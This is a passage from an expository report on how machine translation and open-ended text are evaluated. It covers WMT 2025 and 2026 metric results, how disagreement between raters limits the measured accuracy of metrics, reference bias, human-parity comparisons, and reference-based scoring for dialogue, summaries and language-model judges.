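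More languages also brought a new kind of failure. Some systems translated into standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the wrong script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were actually bad. For Serbian, chrF reached only 17%, compared with 42% for COMET-22 and 74% for GPT-4.1, even though the reference it compares against is in the right language and script. Its lead in 2025 therefore didn't come from detecting very bad translations.

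Nobody has isolated the effect of the harder source texts. Doing so would require easy and hard texts in the same languages, rated by the same method.

The organisers ran follow-up tests on the system rankings. Switching from soft to plain pairwise accuracy changed almost nothing; chrF went from 0.789 to 0.783. Leaving out translation systems that developers may have tuned on metrics raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770, which closed most of its gap to chrF. chrF did much worse in the translation directions with poor references, so poor references can't explain its success.

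Two features of the test that the organisers don't list may also have mattered, and the first is ties. In 2025 most raters gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of marking errors that a formula turned into a score, and the source-only sentinel's accuracy shows that the share of tied pairs fell from about half to a fifth. A language model that gives many translations the same round number will therefore usually be wrong about those pairs. Claude 4's results fit this pattern. It scored 0.833 on systems, where averaging over many texts makes ties harmless, but only 0.352 on segments. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176 on segments, less than it would have scored by calling every pair a tie. Counting the ties in the models' scores would show whether they explain the low segment results.

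*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) supports this explanation. It used the 2025 ratings for English–Chinese and English–Russian, but had language models compare translations in pairs and ranked the translations by the models' votes. These rankings agreed with the raters much better than those of metrics that score each translation separately. The models apparently could detect differences that did not show in their separate scores. However, this was not a fair test of chrF because both directions had weak references.

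The other feature is that, to save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. This may have given chrF and similar metrics an advantage, because the differences chrF detects were large on these inputs. Checking this guess would require ratings for the other half.

The set of translation systems matters too. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, divide the human scores into adequacy, or accuracy of content, and fluency. They then measure how much the systems differ on each:

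balance = variance in adequacy / (variance in adequacy + variance in fluency)

If the systems' adequacy scores have a variance of 9 and their fluency scores a variance of 1, the balance is 0.9. The overall human ranking then mostly reflects adequacy, so metrics sensitive to adequacy rank highest. The same metrics could rank differently on another set of systems that are all about equally accurate. Shayegh and Kazemi found that the balance differs substantially between WMT datasets. In 2025 the organisers slightly favoured small, open systems when choosing whose output to include, which may have shifted the balance again.

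### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* gives the official 2026 results for ten metrics, but not for YiSi-1. The results are averages over the eight translation directions that WMT26 (2026) asked participants to prioritize, including English to Egyptian Arabic, Icelandic and Northern Sámi. WMT again used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level, but the segment-level figures use Pairwise Difference Pearson. The table shows nine of the ten metrics. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and xCOMET is a later relative of COMET that also marks errors.

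| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Prompted models were no longer weak on single segments. The two best scored more than 0.13 higher than chrF, without using a reference. The segments were still long and the languages still varied, so neither condition prevents a prompted model from judging single translations well.

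It is harder to say what changed. The new measure doesn't penalise ties as the old one did, and it gives great weight to large differences, such as those between a usable translation and one in the wrong language. GPT-4.1 had already been much better than chrF at finding such failures in Serbian. But the measure can't fully explain the improvement, because the older Llama 3.3 70B still scored well below chrF on segments. Better models probably account for much of it. The rating process had also changed, with annotators now seeing three outputs at once.

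The other half of the 2025 reversal, in which word overlap beat trained metrics, partly held. chrF was still better than COMET-22, xCOMET and CometKiwi at ranking systems. On segments, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF. BERTScore, among the leaders a year earlier, fell behind both. The switch to references made from machine output could also have affected BERTScore, chrF and COMET-22 differently. For a developer who can't afford to run a large language model on every output, these results give no general reason to prefer a trained metric to chrF. COMET-22 might be the better choice for languages well represented in its training ratings, and chrF for others.

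## How disagreement between raters limits the test of a metric

All the rankings of metrics so far use human ratings as the right answer. But a second rater would often have given different scores, so even a flawless metric couldn't match the ratings exactly. Still, a metric can agree with people more closely than people agree with one another.

### The limit for a perfect metric

Suppose that a rater's score for a translation has two parts:

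score = quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error both have a variance of 1 across the translations, and that different raters' errors are independent. Each rater's scores then have a variance of 2. Two raters' scores share only the quality, so their correlation is 0.5. Statisticians call this correlation the reliability of a rater's scores, meaning the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality.

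A metric that outputs the quality itself has a correlation of about 0.71 with a rater. This is the variance they share, which is 1, divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are 1 for the metric and √2 for the rater. In general, the limit on a metric's correlation with a rater is the square root of the reliability.

Averaging several raters raises the limit because their errors partly cancel. With four raters, the variance of the error falls to 1/4. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and the limit is √0.8, or about 0.89. If single raters correlate at *r*, the general formula for *n* raters is:

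reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The table gives the results for raters whose scores correlate at 0.5. The last column shows how well the average would correlate with the scores of one more person who is not included in it.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Perfect metric | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
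| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The same reasoning applies when researchers count how many pairs of translations a metric puts in the right order. If scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, two sets of scores with correlation ρ agree on a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of the pairs. Two raters who correlate at 0.5 therefore agree on 67% of pairs. A perfect metric would agree with one of them on 75% of pairs, and with the average of four such raters on 85%.

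### What it means to beat one rater

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.55 with a rater, while other raters correlate with that rater at 0.50. Dividing 0.55 by the limit of 0.71 gives the metric's correlation with quality, about 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.71 for a single rater and 0.82 for the average of two. So the metric is more accurate than one rater but less accurate than the average of two.

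*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) checks this arithmetic on fluency ratings of second-language speech by 80 trained raters. A single rater's reliability was 0.371, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average of all 80. The measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect scorer would reach 0.99, so a program could do much better than a typical rater and still be far from perfect. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) finds a similar gap in essay marking. Agreement between two markers understates what a program could achieve, more so when the markers are less reliable.

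Two strong results for translation metrics therefore do not put a metric near the limit set by disagreement between raters. Guttmann and colleagues report that their small models' correlations with human judgments of whole systems exceed the agreement between human annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* finds that, on some tasks, models agree with annotators as well as annotators agree with one another.

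Noisy ratings also make good and mediocre metrics look alike. Metrics that correlate with quality at 0.9 and 0.7 would correlate with a single rater at 0.64 and 0.49, and with the average of four raters at 0.80 and 0.63. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) found that the leading metrics were so close when tested against one annotator's error marks that their order could depend on the choice of annotator. Using several annotators largely solved this.

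Better ratings can also reveal weaknesses in metrics. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* collected 18,800 annotations of translations by the same six systems in news and two technical fields. Averaging several annotations raised agreement between people by up to 0.11. Most of the metrics' apparent robustness on technical texts disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between annotators, and on chemistry texts the metrics did worse than people.

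### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that raters are interchangeable, that their errors are independent of quality and of one another, and that the metric's errors are unrelated to theirs. Its simple form also assumes that every item is equally hard to rate. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit while allowing for more disagreement on some items than on others. Errors that raters share are harder to deal with because they increase agreement between raters.

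Suppose raters tend to overrate fluent translations because they don't check them closely against the source. Quality accounts for 30% of the variance in each rater's scores, this shared bias for 20%, and individual error for 50%, and all are independent. Two raters' scores still correlate at 0.5. The table compares a metric that predicts quality perfectly with one that predicts quality plus the bias.

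| Standard | Metric that predicts quality | Metric that also has the bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Average of four raters | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Average of very many raters | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The biased metric wins every time, and its lead grows with the number of raters because averaging removes their individual errors but not their shared bias. This bias can't be detected from the raters' agreement, so looking for it requires changing the conditions under which people rate.

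*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) examined a practice that was common at the time. Evaluators who could not read the source text compared a machine translation with a human reference. In principle, they should have accepted any translation with the same meaning as the reference, whatever its wording.

The experiment used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each with four professional references. Twenty English speakers formed four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. They rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation conveyed. Five other people, who could read Chinese, rated the same translations against the source.

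One output was "But all this is beyond the control of you." The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average of 3.4. The group whose reference was "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0. Differences in strictness can't explain this, because the group that gave 3.4 was the harshest over the whole test, with an average of 1.98. The other groups' averages were between 2.34 and 2.74.

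On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.37 when they had seen the same reference, 0.33 when they had seen different ones, and 0.34 when they had used the source. Someone choosing a rating method by agreement alone would therefore have preferred a shared reference to the source, although the reference itself produced some of that agreement. Sharing a reference also biases the test in favour of any metric that uses the same one, since the metric and the raters will penalise the same harmless differences from it.

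Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences whose word-overlap scores varied widely across the four references, so the bias is probably smaller on ordinary text. They recommend showing raters the source text, but raters who use it can still share other biases, such as a preference for literal translations.

### Ranking people alongside metrics

To find out how human raters would fare if one tested them like metrics, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used WMT data for which several people had rated the same translations. These ratings came from four methods:

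| Method | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| SQM | gives a score from 0 to 6 |
| DA+SQM | gives a score from 0 to 100, with descriptions at seven points on the scale |
| MQM | marks each error with its type and severity, which a formula turns into a score |
| ESA | marks each error with its severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100 |

Proietti and colleagues used one set of MQM ratings as the standard, because experienced annotators had produced it with the most detailed method. They then ranked the other sets of ratings among the metrics, treating each set as another metric's output.

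No single person had rated a whole test, so each set of ratings combined several people's work. If the same rater contributed to both the standard and a competing set, the agreement between the two sets would be inflated. To avoid this in the 2020 English–German data, where six raters had produced three ratings of each translation, the team split the raters into three non-overlapping groups. They used a program to look for the split that kept the most segments. Similar steps on other tests left between 145 and 1,065 source segments, with 9 to 15 translations of each.

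The table shows pairwise accuracy with ties, WMT's measure for single segments, as a percentage. The best metric is the one with the highest score on that test.

| Test | Other MQM groups | Other human ratings | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 58.9, 56.8 | 47.0–49.4 | BLEURT-20, 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 55.7, 52.8 | 43.9–47.9 | BLEURT-extended, 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 61.1, 55.6 | 46.0 | MetricX-23, 59.3 |
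| 2022 English–Chinese | 47.6, 47.1 | 36.3 | MetricX-23, 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 58.4, 57.7, 46.7 | 46.7–49.7 | MetricX-23 without reference, 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 52.9, 51.7 | 39.4 | XCOMET ensemble, 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | – | 63.8 | MetricX-24, 69.2 |

In 2020, both groups of experts were clearly better than every metric. In 2022, MetricX-23 ranked between the two groups for English–German and slightly ahead of both for English–Chinese. By 2023, the best metrics ranked ahead of all the human raters. The years are not strictly comparable, because the texts and raters changed. The 2020 ranking also omits every version of MetricX, probably because MetricX was trained on that year's ratings.

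People did better at ranking whole systems. For Chinese–English in 2023, the two MQM groups scored 95.5 and 95.2 on soft pairwise accuracy, and the best metric scored 93.2. For English–German, the best metric scored about one point higher than the best human group. Neither difference between the metric and the human groups was statistically significant.

### Why the metrics' lead is weaker than it looks

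Proietti and colleagues think it is premature to say that metrics now judge translations as well as people do. One reason is that pairwise accuracy with ties may be unfair to human raters. This measure is known to favour scores that can take any value, like a metric's, over scores limited to certain values, like the raters'.

The 2024 English–Spanish data show how large this effect can be. The ESA ratings scored 63.8 with MQM as the standard, but the MQM ratings scored only 34.6 with ESA as the standard. The scores differ because MQM gave equal scores to 61% of the pairs, while ESA did so for only 15%. MQM produces many ties because all translations without a marked error get the same score. The measure can turn small ESA differences into ties to match MQM, but it can't separate translations that MQM scored equally. On whole systems, where ties hardly matter, the two directions gave 80.12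 and 80.13.

Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. On the 2023 English–German test, most of the human groups fell into the same statistical group as BLEU at the system level. That test had only 145 segments, so chance may also have played a part.

The translations may have been too similar in accuracy for careful raters to show their advantage. On the 2024 test, even the sentinel metric that sees only the output scored 66.4 at the segment level, higher than the raters who used ESA. Texts with more serious errors might have produced a different ranking.

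Another worry is that a metric trained on ratings may learn the habits of a particular rating method, or even of particular raters, rather than how to judge quality. Proietti and colleagues cite an earlier project that reached exceptionally high agreement by deliberately fitting a metric to the individual raters. Such a metric breaks the assumption that its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

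The team repeated the analysis with other human ratings as the standard, and metrics still ranked level with people or above them. The original result is therefore less likely to have depended on one unusual group of experts. The other difficulties remain, because all the standards use the same translations and the ratings come from single annotators.

The reliability calculation is another reason to interpret the result cautiously. A second rater's scores contain that rater's own errors, while a metric trained on many people's ratings can capture what those ratings have in common. A good metric should therefore beat a second rater, possibly long before it matches a panel of four. So Proietti and colleagues suggest collecting several ratings of each translation and using harder test texts and larger test sets.

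### How much agreement each rating method produces

Raters who mark errors in detail can still disagree. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) found chance-corrected agreement of 0.21 for 2020 and 0.23 for 2021 between WMT's MQM raters for English–German. Its own MQM raters, who worked in two rounds, reached 0.26 to 0.54, depending on the languages. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced ESA, reports higher agreement for ESA than for MQM. When it compared two sets of MQM annotations, only half of the errors overlapped.

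Lavie and colleagues had two raters mark errors in most of the 2025 translations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the two raters' marks averaged 47, while the best automatic system averaged 13. But the overlap between raters ranged from 12 for English–Japanese to 93 for English–Maasai. Raters often marked entire Maasai segments as wrong, which makes it easy to agree on where the error is.

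Contrastive ESA, or cESA, asks for the same marks and scores as ESA, in steps of five points, but can show several translations of a text side by side. Zouhar and colleagues tested the side-by-side display on ten systems, with these results:

| Translations on screen | Difference between two raters | Difference when one rater scores twice | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 78 |
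| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 55 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 54 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 59 |

Raters agreed most closely when they scored three translations at a time, which also took 31% less time than scoring them one at a time. Raters who gave everything a score near 80 would differ by very few points, so a smaller difference is not always an improvement. Zouhar and colleagues therefore checked how well part of the data reproduced the full ranking of systems. Three translations at a time again did best, but only slightly. WMT chose cESA ratings as the standard for its 2026 test of metrics.

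The choice of raters can matter more than the method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA raters with more highly qualified people who followed nearly the same procedure. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on a segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. The more qualified raters spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Some of the extra marks may be matters of opinion, but a rater can't find many subtle errors in half a minute, and two hurried raters who miss the same error will be counted as agreeing.

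Software can raise agreement artificially as well. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters started from errors marked by an automatic system, and could keep, remove or add marks. Scores calculated from their final marks agreed unusually well, which the paper attributes to the shared starting point. The scores that raters gave directly also agreed better than with ordinary ESA, so the help may have had a real benefit too, but it is hard to tell how much because the raters had all seen the same suggestions.

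In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had people review and edit existing MQM annotations. This increased agreement between two sets of annotations that had no rater in common, so it probably improved them. However, when the team added false error marks where no earlier annotator had found an error, reviewers left more of them unchanged than the team had expected.

### Where a second rater did better than the metrics

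People have a clearer advantage over metrics when the errors are obvious. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics and a second rater identified translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for translation from English, with the source-only sentinel as a rough floor.

| Language | Second rater | Best metric | Source-only sentinel |
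|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 67 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 16 | 13 |

For Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, the second rater was better than every one of the more than 40 metrics. These translations often use the wrong dialect or script, which is obvious to anyone who reads the language. The comparison favored the metrics, because the best metric differs by language and each metric's cut-off score was chosen to work best on the same data.

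For Russian, the second rater did no better than the sentinel. The two raters hardly ever scored the same translations below 10, and when they disagreed, either could have been wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that people are bad at recognising terrible Russian translations, and we can't use these ratings to judge whether a metric is better than a person.

### TransRubric and ten annotators

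In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's translation team compared its evaluation tool, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators. TransRubric has language models list a translation's errors and then score it from 0 to 100. Each annotator scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English once, and TransRubric scored each translation ten times. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for TransRubric's ten runs.

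One of these figures measures how much ten people's scores differ, and the other measures how much one tool's scores vary across repeated runs. It would be fairer to compare the tool with one person scoring the same translations repeatedly, or the ten people with ten different models. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since a program that gave every translation a score of 80 would have a standard deviation of zero.

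There were three translations of each source text, which made 651 pairs in total. TransRubric preferred the same translation as the standard in 390 of them (59.9%), which made it more accurate than seven of the ten annotators. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best three got 391, 393 and 399 pairs right (60.1% to 61.3%). The scores of these three and TransRubric are so close that their order could easily be due to chance.

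Translation experts made the standard by revising the ten annotators' scores and averaging the results, so each annotator contributed to it. *Hy-MT3* acknowledges that this may have favoured the humans. A test with a separate panel would avoid this problem. It could also measure how well the average of two or three annotators does, since someone deciding whether to replace a panel with a tool needs that result rather than the one for a typical annotator.

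### Noise and differences in taste

Two people may score a translation differently because one of them was tired or overlooked an error, or because they want different things from a translation. Collecting more ratings solves the first problem but not the second.

Suppose that half of the raters care only about accuracy and the other half only about style, and that the two qualities vary independently. As before, each rater's error has the same variance as the quality that rater cares about. Two raters from the same half correlate at 0.5, and two from different halves don't correlate at all. A metric that gives equal weight to accuracy and style correlates at 0.5 with every rater. If we average enough raters from both halves, the metric's correlation with the average approaches 1, even though its correlation with each rater is still only 0.5. A metric adjusted to each rater's half could reach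 0.71.

Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement is momentary by having people rate the same translation twice. In the cESA study's small trial of ordinary ESA, two raters differed by 15.9 points on average, and the same rater's two scores differed by 5.9. If the two sets of differences have similarly shaped distributions, the ratio of the squared averages gives the share that comes from momentary noise, which is 35/253, or about 14%. For cESA with two translations on screen, the share is about 55%. The true shares may be higher, because raters could remember their earlier scores or go back to them.

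The remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters, and taste is only one of them. Some raters score everything lower, which researchers can correct by adjusting each rater's average if everyone has rated some of the same translations. Others miss errors because they know the language or the subject less well, and training raters or selecting them better can reduce this problem.

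If raters still differ after that, the average is a poor guide to what any of them wants. Clear instructions can resolve some disagreements. A rater who knows that a translation is for a legal contract has less reason to reward lively style than one who imagines it is for a magazine. Where readers want different things, researchers can report agreement separately for each group if they have kept the individual ratings.

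## Evaluating open-ended tasks with reference scores

Conversation and summarising leave the writer more choice about what to say than translation does, and metrics borrowed from translation did much worse on these tasks. Some newer designs use references better, and even a weak metric can reduce how many human ratings a comparison needs.

### Chat replies scored against one reference

By 2016, chatbot researchers were routinely reporting BLEU scores, usually with a single reference. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared such scores with human ratings. In one of their examples, someone suggests seeing a film, and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0.

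The experiment used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. Each had five possible replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, three chatbot replies and one that a person wrote for the test. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table uses Spearman's correlation to show how closely each metric's ranking of the replies matched their ranking by average rating. BLEU-2 counts matching runs of up to two words, and METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. The embedding average compares the average word vector of each text.

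| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The two halves of the group of raters agreed almost perfectly, so rater noise can't explain these results. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric had a correlation clearly different from zero. But each dataset had only 100 replies, so the estimates are rough. The true correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter could be from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the study could have missed a weak correlation on Ubuntu.

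Even BLEU's modest success on Twitter depended partly on words that carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed very common words and punctuation, BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU scores also varied with length. Replies close to the reference in length averaged 0.17 on single-word BLEU, while those that differed by six words or more averaged 0.10, even though people rated the two groups about equally.

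The embedding metrics also showed statistically clear differences between the chatbots. On Ubuntu, one chatbot scored 0.650 on the embedding average and a simpler one scored 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Without the human ratings, this would have looked like solid evidence that the first chatbot was better. But the small margins show only that the metric would give similar averages on other conversations of the same kind.

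### Five references for each reply

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, tested whether more references would help. They took 1,000 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset and cut them off at a total of 6,740 points. For each point, crowdworkers wrote four alternatives to the original reply. In a check on 100 of the points, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

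In one conversation, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and a chatbot answers that it will grab the bill and be right back. The original reference is a question about how everything was, so the chatbot's reply scored only 0.03 on BLEU-2, although raters gave it 5 out of 5. One of the new references is "i'll be right back with it", and with all five references the score rose to 0.33.

In the main test, people rated 500 replies by four chatbots and a person. All 11 metrics correlated better with the ratings when they used the best match among five references instead of the original reference alone. Pearson's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.29 for BLEU-2 and from 0.14 to 0.28 for ROUGE-L. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five references, and references after the eighth added hardly any. More references of the same kind would therefore probably not have raised these correlations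 far above 0.3. Rater noise explains at most a small part of why the correlations stayed low, since each reply had up to five ratings and the raters agreed moderately well.

More references did correct one serious mistake. For each metric, the table compares human replies with those of the highest-scoring chatbot over the whole test set. Vector extrema and greedy matching are two ways of comparing word vectors.

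| Metric | Person, 1 reference | Best chatbot, 1 reference | Person, several references | Best chatbot, several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| METEOR | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.304 |
| Vector extrema | 0.482 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| Greedy matching | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.765 |

With one reference, a chatbot scored higher than people on every metric, as did the system that always gave the most common answer in the traffic example. These chatbots were known for dull, common replies. With several references, people scored clearly higher on the word-overlap metrics, but one chatbot still scored slightly higher than people on both vector metrics. The human scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the same crowdworker wrote all four new replies to a conversation and had instructions to vary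 them.

Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for questions whose possible replies vary more, so "What did you do yesterday?" would get more than "Would you like to dance?" A fixed budget would then cover more of the acceptable replies, but scores on the two questions would no longer be comparable without adjusting for the number of references.

### Summaries that people preferred

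Reference scores can mislead even for summaries, which are more constrained than chat because the article limits what they can say. Until 2022, researchers generally trusted differences of about 5 ROUGE points or more. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found much larger differences in which the summaries people preferred scored lower.

They compared three systems. BRIO was trained on thousands of news articles paired with reference summaries, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarising. GPT-3, in a version trained to follow instructions, received only the article and a request to summarise it in a given number of sentences. Three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article, for 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. These articles had no reference summaries, so the team computed the automatic scores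 on 500 older articles from each of several standard datasets.

| System | Chosen as best, CNN | Chosen as best, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

The references were a large part of the problem. The CNN references were the bullet points published with each article. For the BBC, the dataset's creators had removed each article's first sentence and used it as the summary, so a reference could contain facts that were missing from the text to be summarised. BRIO had been trained to imitate these references, and ROUGE-L measured how closely its summaries matched them. T0 also scored higher than GPT-3 on every dataset except Newsroom, the only one of the four that T0 had not been trained on.

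BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of words, still ranked GPT-3 last or tied for last on the CNN and BBC data. Reference-free metrics did not solve the problem either, since none of them ranked the three systems as people did on both kinds of news. Some of these metrics were trained on the same reference summaries, so they can inherit the faults of those references even though they don't use them when scoring an output. Researchers had tested the others only on older systems.

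People did not agree on a single ideal summary either. All three raters agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. At least one rater chose the runner-up, BRIO for CNN and T0 for the BBC, for more than 60%. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) also based its comparison on human evaluation because automatic metrics might not be reliable.

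### Language models as judges of open-ended answers

Language-model judges can also rate open-ended answers without a reference, using the same instructions as human raters. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* with open-ended requests, such as one for a news report about a new shopping complex. People rated answers by 16 language models to 46 requests in each of ten languages, with separate scores from 1 to 7 for following the instructions, sounding natural and being coherent. Thirteen of the models then rated the same answers.

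In a second task, the models summarised customer reviews written in several languages. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with people on which of two systems was better, and on whether one of two outputs for the same request was better or the two were tied.

| Judge | Answers, systems | Answers, single outputs | Summaries, systems | Summaries, single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
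| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Ten of the 16 systems had average human scores between 5.87 and 6.13, so ranking whole systems was not trivial, and the best judges probably ordered many closely matched pairs correctly. The smallest judges did little better than chance on the open-ended answers.

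The results for single outputs were much weaker. They are hard to interpret on their own, because scores from 1 to 7 produce many ties and a second human rater would also have disagreed with the first. But every judge was least accurate about how natural an answer sounded. Accuracy would have been most useful there, because the systems differed most in naturalness.

Good agreement on how systems rank can also hide poor judging. On the summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost everything that between four and nine of the systems wrote, yet it ordered 91% of the system pairs correctly. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that system-level agreement may come from superficial features of the text. Every judge was also one of the systems under test, so a model could favour its own writing. All the judges were released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models did much better on single translations in 2026,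 so they may also do better here.

The organisers did use a reference metric to prepare the test. They had language models translate the requests from English and discarded any version with a chrF score below 30 against a machine translation. This was meant to catch cases where a model had answered the request instead of translating it. A low score is good evidence of such a large error, and people checked the remaining translations anyway.

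Showing the judge a reference answer can supply a fact it lacks, such as the year in which a character wakes up. In the 2025 translation test, the prompted metric TASER scored single translations more accurately with a reference than without one. But the judge may also penalise harmless differences from the reference, as the human raters of Chinese translations did. Such differences are larger and more common in advice and opinions. A developer can test for this problem by having the judge rank the same answers against two equally good references in turn. If the ranking changes, the judge is relying too much on similarity to the reference.

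### True references and false ones

TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, has both true and false reference answers. One way to score an output is to subtract its similarity to the closest false answer from its similarity to the closest true one. The output counts as true if the result is positive. Any answer on the right subject shares some words with both kinds of reference, so the subtraction removes much of the credit for those words, which would otherwise raise the floor score.

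Suppose the question is whether we use only ten percent of our brains. The true reference is "No, we use all of our brains" and the false one is "Yes, we use only ten percent of our brains". The crude word count from the rope example gives these scores:

| Output | Similarity to true | Similarity to false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| We use the whole of our brains | 0.71 | 0.63 | +0.09 |
| We use about half of our brains | 0.71 | 0.63 | +0.09 |
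| We don't use only ten percent of our brains | 0.63 | 0.89 | −0.26 |

The last output is true but counts as false because it repeats the misconception to deny it. A metric that handles negation could correct this. The second output counts as true because nobody listed the falsehood it contains, and correcting that would take a longer list or a judge with knowledge of the facts.

The method requires writing lists of true and false reference answers and choosing a similarity metric before the test. It works best when the likely errors are few and well known, as they are with popular myths. It can't detect an error that resembles none of the listed false answers, and it doesn't measure whether a true answer is useful.

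### Matching a short answer

Answer matching uses a language model to judge whether a free response gives the same answer as a short reference. The response can take any form. For the NarrativeQA question about how Oscar is related to Dana, the reference is "Her son", but a matcher can accept "Dana's son" or a full paragraph that ends with the same conclusion.

Matching responses to a reference answer requires a question with one correct answer, or a complete list of the correct ones. Test designers also need to keep the matching model and its instructions constant, including the rules for responses that give two answers or add a false detail to a correct one. A matcher given only the final answer can't detect bad reasoning behind it, and if the reference is wrong, the matcher will reject correct responses.

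Even a perfect matcher doesn't make the method suitable for open-ended questions. In the traffic example, we assumed a perfect matcher, and the system that always blamed too many cars still scored higher than people. A perfect matcher recognizes the same answer in different words, but people in that example gave answers with different meanings.

### Turning a reference into a checklist

Another option is to break a reference into separate requirements and have a person or a model check each one. For example, the request for a news report about a new shopping complex asked who would enjoy it and what activities it would offer. The reference report might give an opening date and mention families, a cinema, an ice rink and a free concert.

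If each of these becomes an item, a good report with an opening date, families, a climbing wall and a food market meets only two of the five. The reference writer invented the cinema, the ice rink and the concert, which the request didn't call for. Both reports would meet items such as "names a group of visitors" and "describes at least two activities". Most of the work in writing a checklist is separating what the task requires from what one writer happened to choose.

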